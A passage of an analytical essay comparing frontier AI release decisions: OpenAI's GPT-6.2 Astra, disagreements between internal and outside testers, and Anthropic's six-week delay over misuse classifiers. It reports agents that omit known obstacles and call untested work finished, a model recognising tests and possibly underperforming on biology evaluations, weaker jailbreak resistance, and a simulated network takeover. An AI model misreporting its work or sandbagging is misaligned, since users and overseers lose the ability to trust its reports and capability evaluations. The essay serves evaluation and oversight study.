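GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. In the system card, as Mowshowitz quotes it, OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller Sol its most capable released models for cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first released model to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement. On the public Epoch Capabilities Index, it was about level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

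Both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, especially those for agents, but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. For example, an agent that can't run a program's tests because a password is missing might describe the work as finished without mentioning that the code is untested. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. Early versions of both new models resisted jailbreaks less well, so OpenAI changed which high-risk requests the models refuse. Mowshowitz says this only partly made up for the decline.

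OpenAI released the model with expanded monitoring and limited more strictly who could use it with fewer refusals. Later findings about the model concern what it can do. On 1 December, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of a simulated, well-protected company network in every completed run. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards against this kind of use. The finding makes those safeguards more important, but neither it nor OpenAI's reply addresses how often the released model misreports its work.

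### What separated 6.1 from 6.2

OpenAI hasn't published a minimum score for honesty or scope that would explain why it held back one model and released the other. But the two decisions are inconsistent with some simple rules. The table shows what three rules would have recommended, with GPT-6 Astra as the baseline.

| Rule | GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Release any model that is more capable | Release | Release |
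| Block any model whose conduct is worse on any test | Block | Block |
| Block any model that is worse at staying within scope | Block | Release |
| Actual decision | Blocked | Released |

The first rule doesn't fit the decision on 6.1, and the second doesn't fit the decision on 6.2. The third fits both if scope was among the tests on which 6.2 did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's statement about agents suggests that it was but doesn't confirm it. An overall judgement could also explain both decisions, if the decline in 6.2 was smaller or if OpenAI relied on its expanded monitoring to catch any remaining problems. Outsiders can't tell these explanations apart without results for both models on the same tests.

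Which explanation is right matters to customers who run agents unattended. If scope has a fixed minimum, they can expect the next model to meet it too. If release depends on an overall judgement, a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh a decline in scope next time.

OpenAI released 6.2 despite a known decline in honest reporting, so it appears to have treated honest reporting as somewhat negotiable. That may be defensible for a chatbot whose answers people check, but it is harder to defend for an agent whose user reads only its report, because an omitted obstacle may stay hidden until something fails. Chained comparisons are a danger here too, since a small rise in omissions with each release could pass as no real change.

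### Where inside and outside testers disagreed

The AISI result could give the impression that outside testers always find more danger than developers do. Results on dangerous abilities don't support that.

| Model and ability | OpenAI | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, attacks on hardened systems | Critical | Irregular: no success against fully hardened targets |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, hacking | Its most capable release | AISI: at the frontier; Irregular: no improvement on GPT-6 Astra |
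| GPT-6.2 Astra, biology | Slight decline on some tests, slight progress on harder ones | Sequitur Research: large improvement; SecureBio: gains and declines |

OpenAI's assessment of GPT-6 Astra was more alarming than that of the security company Irregular. OpenAI's experts had seen the model find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turn them into working attacks. Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, enough to pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that it didn't succeed against fully hardened targets.

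AISI's December results lend some support to OpenAI. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also took over the simulated network in every completed run, typically in about 43 hours and for $429, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168. However, AISI had switched off one of Windows' main protections, no human defenders were watching, and a mistake in the network gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Irregular's and AISI's findings could both be accurate for the systems attacked in each test.

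Mowshowitz has a more worrying explanation for the conflicting biology results. He thinks GPT-6.2 Astra probably detected that it was being tested and underperformed, deliberately or not. This is possible, and the model did show more signs of recognising tests. But the testers used different questions and methods, which would produce some disagreement anyway. If the model underperformed only in tests it recognised, its scores should be lower in the more recognisable ones, which testers could check.

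When two testers disagree about whether a model has a dangerous ability, a sound demonstration that it does should usually outweigh a failure to find it, because testers can fail for many reasons. When they disagree about how a model behaves, a demonstration shows that it will misbehave under some conditions, and the release team still has to judge how common those conditions are. The most direct way to resolve a disagreement is for each tester to run the other's scenarios. If Astra still left the planted system alone when AISI ran OpenAI's test, and still attacked when OpenAI ran AISI's, the cause would be the scenarios. If Astra instead attacked when AISI ran OpenAI's test and left the system alone when OpenAI ran AISI's, the cause would be the harness, the settings or the grading.

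Time limits what outside testers can add before a launch. Apollo had three days for testing, and AISI published its comparison with Sol weeks after the release. A developer can weigh outside results in its release decision only if it gives testers access early enough to finish before the launch.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company would delay the public release of its latest model. He said that Anthropic's misuse classifiers, which detect attempts to use a model for harm, "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic also limited its employees' use of a frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring.

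The model in Johnson's report was delayed because of a safeguard evaluation, and evidently not because of its headline benchmark results. The report gives no benchmark scores for the model, so readers can only infer those results from Amodei's description of more capable models.

Greater ability counted against release in this case because it raised the standard the filters had to meet. Suppose, with invented figures, that an older model scores 50 for ability and a newer one scores 60, and that the same filters block 97% of harmful requests to either. The filters need to block at least 95% for the older model and 99% for the newer one. An average of ability and protection would rise from 73.5 to 78.5, although only the older model is ready for release. An if-then rule of the kind Stelling and colleagues describe avoids this error.

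Johnson reports that Amodei also meant the delay to nudge other companies towards calling for a larger halt. In the same essay, Amodei argued for new legislation and said he was open to compulsory pauses in training. The stated reason may still be true, since he called such delays costly and a company would have cheaper ways to make a political point. But outsiders have only Anthropic's word that the filters fell short.

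Amodei said that Anthropic could extend the delay if its progress on safety and security wasn't satisfactory by January. The passages that Johnson quotes don't include the share of attacks that the filters must stop, so readers couldn't tell whether a release in January meant that the filters had improved or that Anthropic had accepted a lower standard.
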